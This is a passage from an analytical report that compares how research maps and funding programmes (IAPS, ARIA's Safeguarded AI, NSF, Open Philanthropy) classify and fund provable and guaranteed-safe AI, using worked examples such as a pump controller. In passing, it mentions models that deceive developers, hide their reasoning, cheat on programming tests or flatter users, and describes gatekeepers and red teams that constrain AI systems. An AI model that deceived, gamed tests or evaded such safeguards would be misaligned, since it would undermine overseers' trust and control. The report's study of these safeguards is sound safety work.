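The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has produced two maps that group the research differently. For the earlier map, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the single category that fitted best. Two papers (3%) fell under "safety by design", compared with 31 under better use of human feedback and 19 under mechanistic interpretability.

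Delaney and colleagues define the category as "novel approaches to building intrinsically safe AI systems", for instance with formal proofs. Its three members are guaranteed-safe AI; agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously; and whole brain emulation, which would model an AI closely on the human brain. According to Delaney and colleagues, the common feature is that all three are alternatives to deep learning.

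This is doubtful for guaranteed-safe AI. Delaney and colleagues argue that guarantees are hard to obtain for deep learning because nobody understands well enough how the networks reason. But guaranteed-safe AI can treat a network as a black box, and Bengio's version trains neural networks.

The count of two is also a poor measure of work on guaranteed-safe AI in particular. Both papers could be about agent foundations, so the companies may have published nothing on guaranteed-safe AI. But a relevant paper that fitted two categories could have been counted under robustness, and the count leaves out unpublished work.

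The grouping still helped Delaney and colleagues identify what companies would leave undone. They saw few commercial reasons to pursue safety by design, because it attracts little public attention, regulators can't easily require speculative research, and it seemed unlikely to make current products more useful. They concluded that it might progress slowly without outside support, and noted that the British government was already backing guaranteed-safe AI with £59m through ARIA.

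The other IAPS map, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), asked researchers to rate parts of a list of 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. The first category, "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems", is described as including frameworks that "ensure provably correct and robust behavior". It has six sub-areas, with guaranteed-safe AI and formal verification listed separately. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" names world models and guaranteed-safe AI, and gives the position paper as its first example. "Formal verification of AI systems" covers proofs that a model withstands adversarial inputs or conforms to stated safety properties. The other four sub-areas are closer to agent foundations and control theory.

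### What the experts' ratings can support

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one sub-area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated sub-areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving a sub-area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning over 100 deaths or $10bn of damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they call promise, and ranked the 76 sub-areas that had at least three ratings on each scale.

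| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 72 |

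Both kinds of provable safety rank below the middle, but their exact ranks are uncertain. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, and their tractability ratings had a variance of 2.97, so the standard error of the average is about 0.5. The sub-area would rank about 28th if the true average were one standard error higher, and about 58th if it were one standard error lower. The top rank is at least as uncertain, because the sub-area in first place had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

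Verifiable architectures had the highest variance that O'Brien and colleagues report for any sub-area, at 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Ratings spread evenly over the five points would have a variance of only about 2, so some of the twelve experts must have given the top rating and others the bottom one on both questions. The middling average therefore obscures a split between experts who think the approach could prevent a catastrophe and experts who think it would make no difference.

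The answers were anonymous, so it isn't clear which experts held which view. O'Brien and colleagues first invited lead authors whose papers they had chosen as examples for each sub-area, so some raters may have been judging their own field. Agent-foundations theorists would have found their work in the same category and may also have rated neighbouring sub-areas.

The tractability question is also a poor fit for provable safety. ARIA's £59m was several times the hypothetical $10m, so a supporter of the approach could reasonably doubt that a further $10m would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term and expensive research. Their ranking is a fair guide for a funder with $10m to spend by 2027, but a weak guide to whether guaranteed-safe AI would be worth a large programme.

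### Maps of who does the work

Some maps have no heading for provable safety because they list people and organisations. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which Thomas Larsen and a co-author worked on in the summer of 2022, summarises 24 approaches in a table, mostly under the name of an organisation or a lead researcher. None of the rows mentions formal verification.

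They could have listed older work on verification, though not guaranteed-safe AI, which got its name in May 2024. In 2015, Russell and colleagues put verification first among their four headings and cited research on verifying neural networks from as early as 2006. O'Brien and colleagues' examples of formal verification include papers from 2021 and 2022.

Thomas and Eli explain the gap by saying that they were "not very familiar with most of the academic alignment work being done" and included only a few academics. Their entry on the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, focuses on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to help a person while still learning what that person wants. It doesn't mention verification, although Russell had written about that too. The omission seems to reflect unfamiliarity with the work rather than a judgement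 on it.

Greater familiarity might not have led to a favourable entry, however. In the entry on a different organisation, Thomas gave less than a 10% chance that "logic/mathy/decision theory stuff" would help align artificial general intelligence. He also gave about a 95% chance that deep learning would reach that level, and he criticised other proposals for having no way to work with deep learning.

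The AISafety.com map is a visual directory of organisations, programmes and projects. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced its current design in April 2025, with 16 categories ranging from advocacy to podcasts. The map's research categories include "Conceptual research" and "Empirical research", which describe how people work but not what kind of assurance they seek. A group that proves theorems about AI-written code could go under either, so a newcomer looking for everyone working on provable safety would have to open the listings one at a time.

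### One program on seven maps

Suppose a language model writes the control program for a hospital pump that gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button. The pump must never deliver more than 5 milligrams in any hour, so the program records the past hour's doses and grants a request only if the new total would be 5 milligrams or less. The language model also supplies a short proof that the limit holds for every possible sequence of requests, and a small trusted program checks each step of the proof. The limit holds because the program checks the total before each dose, and the hourly total can only fall between doses.

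This proof does not model the patient. Someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly might be harmed at 3 milligrams an hour. The specification for a second version of the program therefore requires the concentration of the drug in the blood to stay below a dangerous level. Proving this requires a mathematical description of how patients absorb and clear the drug, which is a world model in the sense of guaranteed-safe AI. The table shows where each version would go.

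| Map | Program with a dose limit | Program with a model of the patient | Place of provable safety on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Verification | Verification, with the truth of the patient model under validity | Spread over two main headings |
| Thomas and Eli | No label, only the developer's row | The same | Absent |
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety by design, on the short definition | Safety by design, as guaranteed-safe AI | One of three members of a category |
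| O'Brien and colleagues | Formal verification of AI systems, with some stretching | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | Named in a category, with two sub-areas |
| Robertson | Conceptual or empirical research, depending on the organisation | The same | No research category of its own |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Guaranteed safety by design | The same | Under a heading for safety by design |
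| Bengio and colleagues | Quantitative verification of safety properties | The same | One subsection |

Several of these labels fit poorly. The pump program comes with a formal proof, so it matches the short definition of safety by design on the map of company research. But an ordinary deep-learning model wrote it, so it is not an alternative to deep learning. In the survey, formal verification means verifying AI models and algorithms, and a pump controller is neither. Only the 2026 Consensus explicitly names AI-written code, but its overview suggests that program synthesis belongs under design, while the document covers it under verification.

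The second version matters more for patients and is much harder to build, because the pharmacology has to be right. Only the survey labels it differently from the first. Russell and colleagues' categories would at least cover the question of whether the patient model is accurate. On the other five maps, both versions would fall under the same heading, such as "safety by construction" in the 2025 shallow review.

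### What a wider heading gains and loses

The number of maps that use a wide heading is weak evidence that it is the natural choice, because the maps draw on one another. Both IAPS documents and the 2025 Consensus used the same 2024 review of open problems by Usman Anwar and co-authors. The 2026 Consensus complements *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and two of the Consensus's three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on that report.

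A better argument for a wide heading is that the tools overlap. The software that checks the pump proof could also check a proof about a containment measure or an operating-system kernel, so improving it helps all three. A heading such as "verification" helps readers find those tools. It also brings in people who already have the skills. The developers of seL4 weren't proposing a plan for safe superintelligence, so there would be no reason to mention them in a map with an entry only for guaranteed-safe AI.

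Wide headings are also more likely to get enough survey ratings, and they need less revision as the field changes. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas because too few people rated them. If they had divided verifiable architectures into separate entries for world models, specifications and verifiers, some of those might have been dropped too. The heading that Russell and colleagues chose in 2015 could cover proofs about AI-written code without any change, whereas a list of organisations from 2022 needs constant revision.

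The main drawback of a wide heading is that a judgement about everything under it can be true of only some of its contents. Delaney and colleagues call safety by design a set of speculative, longer-term bets that are unlikely to make products more useful. This is plausible for whole brain emulation, but much less so for proof-checked code, which a company that sells an AI programming assistant would have good commercial reasons to want. A separate entry might have led them to a different forecast of what companies would do.

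The survey has a similar problem because one of its category names puts provable safety beside "theoretical foundations". O'Brien and colleagues report that theoretical approaches clustered at the bottom of their ranking, and a hurried reader could easily apply this finding to provable safety. Their examples, however, come from the theory of deep learning, such as the study of how training algorithms find solutions. Averaging over the category would also understate the promise of verifiable architectures, which rank 45th. The mean promise of the category's six sub-areas is about 10.7, which would rank 62nd.

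A heading like "verification" also draws attention to the proof, which was the easy part of the pump example. It was harder to establish whether 5 milligrams is a safe limit and how the drug behaves in a real patient. The 2026 Consensus discusses specification at length, but in a separate part, using the examples of chatbots that flatter their users and models that cheat on programming tests. It doesn't connect these to the problem of writing a specification that a verifier could use. World models get less attention than specification, since none of the seven maps gives them their own heading.

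Wide headings are reasonable in a directory such as Robertson's, since a map has to stop somewhere and anyone interested can read the position paper. They are less reasonable in documents meant to guide research funding. A funder who reads in the Consensus that verification isn't yet practical for frontier systems can't tell what the obstacle is. If proofs take too long to find, the money should go to better theorem provers. If nobody can describe the system's surroundings accurately enough, it should go to people who build scientific models, who may never have used a theorem prover. Russell and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in 2015 by adding one heading, "validity", which made it clear that a correct proof could still rest on a false assumption or the wrong requirement.

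## Funding calls written around safety guarantees

A funding call describes a field, as a research map does, but it also decides what some researchers will work on for the next few years. Two public funders have built programmes around safety guarantees. ARIA has run Safeguarded AI since 2024, and NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in the US, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The two funders wanted different properties guaranteed and accepted different evidence, and ARIA has since changed its position on both.

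### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out the thesis behind the ARIA programme he directed at the time. Test questions and red-teaming cover only the cases that somebody tries, so he wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite range of starting conditions.

He proposed to get it with a gatekeeper, a safeguard that lets an autonomous AI system act only within agreed limits. To build one, human experts first write a world model and a safety specification with help from AI models, and people then audit both. Other AI models search for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification. Developers also train the controller, which might balance an electricity grid, to be easy to verify. They add a backup controller, which has stronger guarantees and takes over when verification fails.

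The AI that finds the proof has to supply a certificate that a simple program can check, so nobody needs to trust the AI. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Some of the certificates that Dalrymple lists, called supermartingales, work like a fair bet. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. A supermartingale certificate gives every state of the system a number that is never below zero. If the number is 1 at the start, never rises on average, and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe. Suitable numbers can be very hard to find but are much easier to check.

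The specification also has to be written carefully. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, a grid controller could fail its specification because a storm injured someone.

Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already understand the subject and where small changes don't make the outcome unpredictable. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. These limits make the plan more realistic, but they also rule out much of what worries people about AI. For example, nobody has a mathematical model of how a chatbot's arguments affect its users that experts would accept as a basis for a proof.

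The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple thought most people expected AI with quantitative guarantees to take 30 years of research and to deliver about 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. On those terms, no country or company would agree to wait. He hoped a successful demonstration would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%. In his simple game-theoretic model, each player would then do best by cooperating as long as the others did.

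ARIA relaxed its standard of evidence soon after the programme started. In the first version of the thesis, from February 2024, it asked the machine learning researchers for sound bounds, which are limits that the true probability of failure can't exceed. In the revised version, it also accepted estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, if the system also searches for the worst case. This corresponds to levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale in the guaranteed-safe AI paper. The change let teams meet the standard without a strict proof, and it admitted methods close to those of Bengio, whom ARIA named as the programme's scientific director.

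### What ARIA asked applicants to deliver

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59m, according to its funding page. The original plan divided the work into three technical areas, and Dalrymple meant each to refute a common objection. The tooling area was meant to show that it is possible to specify safety in the real world, the machine learning area that provably safe AI can compete on performance, and the applications area that organisations would use it.

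| Call | What applicants had to deliver | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects, 15 of them active |
| Applications, phase 1 | Customer requirements, data and first models for a product in one sector | Projects continue to their planned end, but ARIA dropped phase 2 |
| Software and interfaces | Software that implements the theory, and tools for writing and auditing models | Closed to applicants |
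| Social questions | Ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks and govern the technology | Closed to applicants |
| Machine learning, phase 1 | A full research and governance plan for phase 2 | ARIA funded a handful of teams |
| Machine learning, phase 2 | AI that builds world models, reasons from them, verifies safety and trains controllers | ARIA cancelled it |
| Cybersecurity | Security-critical software with machine-checked proofs | Eight projects, and still open |

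The theory teams' work is a long way from any working AI system. According to the project list for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the teams intend to jointly produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which others will write world models and proofs. Several teams use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to combine different kinds of model. A model of a power grid, for example, may need continuous equations for the current, a probabilistic model of demand and a neural network as the controller, and a proof has to cover all of them together. The teams provide the means of stating a guarantee, but this call alone does not produce one.

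The early applications work was much more practical. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, mathematically modelled the processes they described, and looked for places where a gatekeeper would be useful. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project that would use probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification program, to check AI tools that manage business processes.

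ARIA planned its largest single grant for machine learning. Its April 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £1m to up to five teams of one or two people, who would spend three and a half months planning a research organisation. One non-profit would then receive £18m to develop all the AI components.

Applicants also had to show how the non-profit would govern itself and protect its work from theft. Few research calls require applicants to plan for the dangers of success, but it was sensible here because an AI that reliably meets any specification will also meet a harmful one. ARIA also asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for the progress that general-purpose AI would make without their work.

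### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning area

ARIA gave up the plan because general-purpose AI had progressed so much, and the second phase, for which ARIA (2025) had set a deadline of 1 October, never produced a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did.

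This reason for cancelling doesn't count against provable safety, because guarantees become easier for everyone to produce if ordinary models learn to find proofs. But the argument is stronger for finding proofs than for building world models. ARIA later cited results from the vericoding benchmark, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The specifications for those tasks were already written, and none of the tasks required describing a physical system such as a power grid. The cancelled area would have trained AI to help with such descriptions, and it is less clear that general-purpose models will learn to do this well without special effort.

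ARIA then also dropped the second phase of the applications area. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original demonstrations were meant to offer a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now emphasises societal resilience, which means making software and infrastructure hard to attack. Dalrymple had wanted this too, but as one benefit of a scheme meant mainly to change how the world deploys AI.

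Losing the political aim is the more serious setback. The 2024 plan could have succeeded technically and still failed if nobody agreed to use gatekeepers, and ARIA now expects roughly that outcome. Its reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of companies and governments. ARIA has not reported that the mathematics failed, but it never tested whether a gatekeeper works in practice because it stopped two of the areas before their main phase.

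ARIA moved the £18m to tooling, which now covers software, hardware and scientific models as well as physical control systems. It also renumbered the areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in earlier documents and applications in the new thesis. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA has reclassified the programme as well. In May 2026, Ammann still placed Safeguarded AI in a group of ARIA programmes called "Mathematics for Safe AI". By September, ARIA listed it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The programme and its £59m budget remain, but someone reading only the headings might think ARIA had stopped funding AI safety.

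### Proofs for software under attack

The new applications area began with cybersecurity. ARIA's May 2026 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20m to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for important software. Programmers have rarely verified large systems because it takes so much labour. ARIA estimates that the proof of seL4, the operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues cited in 2015, took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year.

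ARIA suggests, for example, that a team could verify the software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections. This software tells each device which other devices exist and how to reach them. The team would have to prove that only authorised devices learn about or reach a given machine, even after somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. As in the speed-limit proof, the team need only show that the property holds at the start and that no event can break it.

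Such a proof needs assumptions about the attacker, which serve as its world model. In this example, ARIA lets applicants assume that the encrypted connections work and that the network receives correct information about who owns each device. If an impostor tricks an administrator into issuing an identity, the impostor may get in even though the proof is correct. The whole call excludes such trickery, along with misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers and attacks that exploit physical effects such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers cause 30–40% of the global cost of cybercrime, so most of that cost would remain even if the work fully succeeded.

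ARIA rules out projects that lack meaningful formal assurances or make vague or inflated claims. It requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs and to make AI central to the work. ARIA doesn't accept a proof on its own, so the call also provides £2–3m for an independent red team, which watches each system being built for six weeks and then spends a week trying to break it. The red team looks for weaknesses in the guarantees, such as an incomplete specification or a false assumption about the hardware. Two years earlier, in 2024, Dalrymple had presented guarantees as an answer to the weaknesses of red-teaming. Using both methods is better than using either alone, because a proof covers inputs that the red team has no time to try, and the red team can question the proof's assumptions.

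ARIA planned to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5–3.5m each, but has announced eight projects. Eight teams at £2.5m each would use up the whole £20m and leave nothing for red-teaming, so either the projects are smaller than planned or ARIA has added money. Applications remain open, and the next cut-off is 31 October 2026. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply, but more than half of the work should normally take place in the UK.

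The new call funds a different kind of provable safety from the original plan. Dalrymple wanted to guarantee the behaviour of an AI controller in the physical world. In the new call, AI helps write and verify the software, but most of the finished software includes no AI. The call is still connected to AI safety because ARIA wants to protect the world from attackers who use AI, and its suggested targets include the computers that run AI models, where a break-in could let somebody steal a model or alter its answers. One of the eight projects also aims to contain AI agents. But counting the full £59m as funding for guaranteed-safe AI now requires a very broad definition of the term.

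### The US programme, where proof was optional

In its 2023 call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF asked for research on systems with machine learning components whose safety could be ensured "with high levels of confidence". NSF required rigorous evidence, obtained "through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof". It published the call more than a year before the paper that named guaranteed-safe AI.

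The "and/or" wording allows proof but does not require it. NSF called it difficult "if not impossible" to verify learned components for every possible input. It expected researchers in many cases to rely on systematically generated tests of realistic but pessimistic conditions. It also mentioned monitoring deployed systems for surprises and, in some instances, inspecting a model's internal logic.

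NSF required applicants to include experiments, but not a theorem. Every applicant had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the assumptions about its environment, and plan how to validate their methods by simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems. NSF returned applications for the larger grants unread if they included no experiment on an actual system.

A team could produce a statistical guarantee of the sort that NSF accepted by simulating 3,000 flights of a delivery drone in randomly chosen bad weather. If none ended in a crash, the team could claim with 95% confidence that the true crash rate is below 1 in 1,000, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of 3,000 safe flights would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is useful evidence, but it applies only to weather like that in the simulator, much as a proof applies only where its world model is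 right.

NSF planned to spend $20m over two years. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5m over four. Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation, observed the selection, but NSF made the decisions.

The first awards show that the rules allowed varied projects. NSF gave $10.9m to 11 projects, six of which mention guarantees, assurance or verification in their titles or summaries. A Pennsylvania team, for instance, wanted to give reinforcement learning (training by reward) mathematical and empirical safety guarantees, and Harvard researchers proposed theoretical assurances for generative AI such as ChatGPT. Among the other five, a Virginia team planned to search for rare situations in which self-driving cars fail and then improve the software, and a Wisconsin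 team worked on detecting data unlike anything a model saw in training. The 2024 shallow review described the programme as roughly classical safety engineering, which seems fair.

The review's figure of $18m in grants for 2024 is less reliable. The GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, also reports that NSF spent $10.9m in the programme's first year, which left about $9m of the planned budget for the second. The $18m is therefore more likely to be an approximate total for both years, unless NSF greatly exceeded its budget.

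The programme is closed to new applicants. NSF set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and has since archived the call. The larger projects can last four years, so some of the research may continue until about 2028.

### Guarantees as one topic among several

A second ARIA programme, *Scaling Trust*, pays for provable guarantees. It opened in February 2026, and one track funds fundamental research on how AI agents can deal with each other securely. According to *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for potential applicants, this track supports work that turns "empirical security into provable guarantees".

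The research is at an early stage. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists topics such as describing hostile AI agents mathematically, and automatically generating and verifying protocols, the rules agents follow when exchanging messages. ARIA, the funding agency, offered £2–3m each to three research centres and smaller sums to between four and twelve other teams. Applicants could be individuals, companies or universities in any country.

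The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, includes provable guarantees in a broader call on security for AI-related systems. Its *Request for Proposals* invites work on formal methods and theorem proving as well as on AI tools for automated red-teaming. Applicants can propose only red-teaming work, so the call does not require provable guarantees.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

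The table compares the funding calls that focused on safety guarantees. It covers the machine learning and applications areas of ARIA's original plan, which were supposed to produce AI systems with safety guarantees.

| Call | Property to guarantee | System | Accepted evidence | Eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, original plan | A low probability of harm in the physical world | AI controllers and decision tools, for instance in power grids | A sound bound with a certificate, or an estimate that becomes correct with unlimited computation | One non-profit for machine learning; companies and other organisations for applications |
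| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Security against a stated kind of attacker | Important software that teams write and verify with AI | A machine-checked proof, followed by red-teaming | Companies, universities and non-profits, mostly in the UK |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Any clearly stated notion of safety for the whole system | Systems with machine learning components | Analysis supported by experiments, with or without proof | US universities and non-profits |
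| Scaling Trust, fundamental research | Security in dealings between AI agents | Agents, their protocols and the devices they use | Provable guarantees, or theory that leads towards them | Individuals and organisations in any country |

Suppose an AI controller decides when a town's batteries should charge and when they should supply the grid. Under ARIA's original plan, a team would model the town's demand and prove that the controller has, say, less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of overloading a cable on any day. Under the NSF programme, the team could simulate thousands of heatwaves and equipment failures, test the controller on a small grid and report the results with a margin of error. A cybersecurity team would prove that the software receiving instructions for the batteries ignores any from an unauthorised sender. Researchers in Scaling Trust might prove that an AI agent buying power for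 a factory can't cheat the agent selling it.

All four teams could advertise a guaranteed system, but the residents could not tell from two of these guarantees whether the controller will overload a cable. The cybersecurity proof would still hold if the controller, an authorised sender, gave a disastrous order. The factory's agent and the supplier's could deal honestly with each other and still agree to draw more power than the cable can carry.

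Each call also excludes work that the other covers. NSF ruled out research on securing learning systems against adversaries, which ARIA's cybersecurity teams would do if they chose to protect the computers that run AI models. ARIA's cybersecurity call does not cover work to show how a drone handles bad weather. A researcher who moved from one programme to the other could still propose a "guarantee" but would have to rewrite nearly all of the proposal.

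Neither programme is accepting proposals to prove that an AI controller is safe in the physical world. NSF's deadlines have passed, and ARIA's open call is for security software. Ammann hopes to return to power grids, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open whether ARIA will run another applications call in 2027.

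## General AI safety funding calls and what they leave out

Provable safety researchers whose work doesn't suit ARIA or the NSF can apply to a general call for AI safety research. In early 2025, *A Call for AI Safety Research* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered roughly $40m over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications came in. Open Philanthropy had also helped fund the NSF programme. The call had no category for provable safety but didn't exclude it, and applicants could propose work that wasn't on the list.

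### Twenty-one areas and an open clause

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five clusters. It marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar, and it advised applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice.

| Cluster | Typical subject | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | Finding inputs that make a model break its rules | 5 | 4 | 0 |
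| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that deceive their developers or hide their reasoning | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Reading and using a network's internal activity | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Theory that predicts how models behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Conceptual work and new plans for superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight favourites are in the first two clusters, where researchers mostly provoke or study bad behaviour in existing models. Open Philanthropy says this adversarial testing is necessary to keep the probability of catastrophe low.

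Open Philanthropy also expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, but gave priority to applications within them. The application began with a 300-word expression of interest. Explaining what a world model and a verifier are could easily take 100 of those words, which an applicant working on a listed topic could use to describe the experiment. However, applicants could submit several expressions of interest, and Open Philanthropy (2025) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to apply even if they were unsure that their project fitted.

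A Coefficient Giving call on AI governance lists ineligible subjects, including governance work without much relevance to global catastrophic risks. The funder's technical call has no such list, though the rules for some individual areas exclude certain projects.

### Proofs about very small networks

The full descriptions of the areas in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) do not mention formal verification, world models or guaranteed-safe AI. The word "specification" appears often, but it usually means the rules a developer has written for a chatbot. In the position paper's terms, such rules are a low-level specification, written in natural language and interpreted by a black-box AI. The word "guarantees" appears in a passage on learning theory, where Open Philanthropy describes the worst-case guarantees from most of the theory as poor and requests research to close the gap between them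 and how well networks perform in practice.

Open Philanthropy's funding call includes formal proofs about a model's behaviour in only one research area, toy models for interpretability. These are very small networks that researchers build to study something that also happens in large ones. Open Philanthropy invites projects that test whether a better understanding of a network's mechanism allows shorter proofs about what it does.

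Suppose a small network is meant to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher who doesn't know how it works can prove it correct by running all 100⁴ = 100 million inputs. If the researcher finds that the network scores each number and always picks the one with the highest score, it may be enough to check that every larger number outscores every smaller one, which takes fewer than 5,000 comparisons. The length of the proof therefore measures how well the researcher understands the network.

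This is formal verification, but the kind that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI need least. In the newsletter issue *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Quinn Dougherty (2025) expects proofs about learned networks to be hopeless for anything beyond toy problems because they take too much computation. The computation needed for one recent proof grew faster than the square of the network's vocabulary size but slower than the cube, so a vocabulary 1,000 times as large would require between a million and a billion times as much. Dougherty wants to use AI to produce formal proofs about other things, such as software, and treats the AI itself as a black box.

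### Estimating a one-in-a-billion failure

The cluster called "Trust from first principles" sounds much more promising. Open Philanthropy introduces it with a comparison to nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of validated theories rather than trial and error. The 2026 Singapore Consensus opens its verification section with nearly the same comparison. Open Philanthropy also wants the benefits of understanding a model without anyone having to understand it in detail, which is one of the main attractions of guaranteed-safe AI.

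One of the two areas in this cluster, a favourite, is estimating rare misbehaviour, a problem that comes from Wu and Hilton. A researcher starts with a model, a formally specified distribution of inputs and some property of the output, such as whether it contains a dangerous command, and tries to estimate how often the property occurs when it is too rare to turn up in random samples. If the true rate is one in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly find nothing.

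Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in testing, then corrects the estimated rate to account for the change. Say a model fails only when three particular words appear together, each of which independently appears in one input in 1,000. A researcher who independently puts each word into half of the test inputs will see the failure in about one test out of eight. Each word is 500 times as common as in normal use, so the true rate is about 1/8 divided by 500³, or one in a billion. The method works well if the researcher has some idea which words matter.

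Activation extrapolation requires no such idea because it uses the network's internal activity. Suppose the model fails whenever some internal quantity exceeds 6, and on ordinary inputs this quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A million tests will almost certainly not produce a failure, but the curve implies about one failure in a billion inputs. This estimate is accurate only if the curve is right. If real users' inputs are more varied, and the standard deviation is 1.2, failures are nearly 300 times as common.

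Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. Open Philanthropy was still more interested in activation extrapolation, because it might work for failures too rare or too complicated for importance sampling to find. It also wanted test cases in which brute-force sampling could check the answer. It referred applicants to SAFE-AI, a Schmidt Sciences funding call.

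The result in either case is an estimate of the chance of failure, which can be too low, whereas the strongest levels of the position paper's verifier scale require a bound on that chance. The formally specified distribution of inputs provides part of what a world model would, because it describes what the AI will encounter, but it does not describe what happens after the AI acts. Such a method could estimate how often a model prescribes more than 5 milligrams of a drug, but not how often a patient comes to harm.

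Some provable safety work, in the broad sense, would therefore have fitted one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas. For instance, ARC's heuristic arguments are meant to predict this sort of rare failure. Elsewhere in the descriptions, Open Philanthropy cites Hilton's explanation of ARC's agenda as an example of good writing about a research plan.

The other area in the cluster is theory about what networks tend to learn in training. Researchers whom the 2025 shallow review lists under asymptotic guarantees could qualify, since they try to prove that a training process produces a safe system in the limit. But Open Philanthropy does not accept theory that relies heavily on unrealistic assumptions, and applicants must check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. A theorem that needs unlimited data and training time would be hard to justify under this rule, unless the team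 also studied how quickly real training approaches the limit. Work on world models doesn't fit this area because its subject is the AI's surroundings.

Open Philanthropy prefers experiments to mathematics wherever experiments can answer the question. But it accepts that experiments can't answer questions that would require searching every possible input, and that this problem will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Supporters of provable safety start their argument from this same limitation.

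### New plans for superintelligence

Guaranteed-safe AI fits most obviously under "moonshots", the area for entirely new agendas for aligning AI far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy wanted a way to predict how such systems would behave in unfamiliar situations or, failing that, to tell whether their possible actions are safe enough. A gatekeeper is designed to check whether actions are safe enough, so guaranteed-safe AI fits the call's purpose better than it fits the list of areas.

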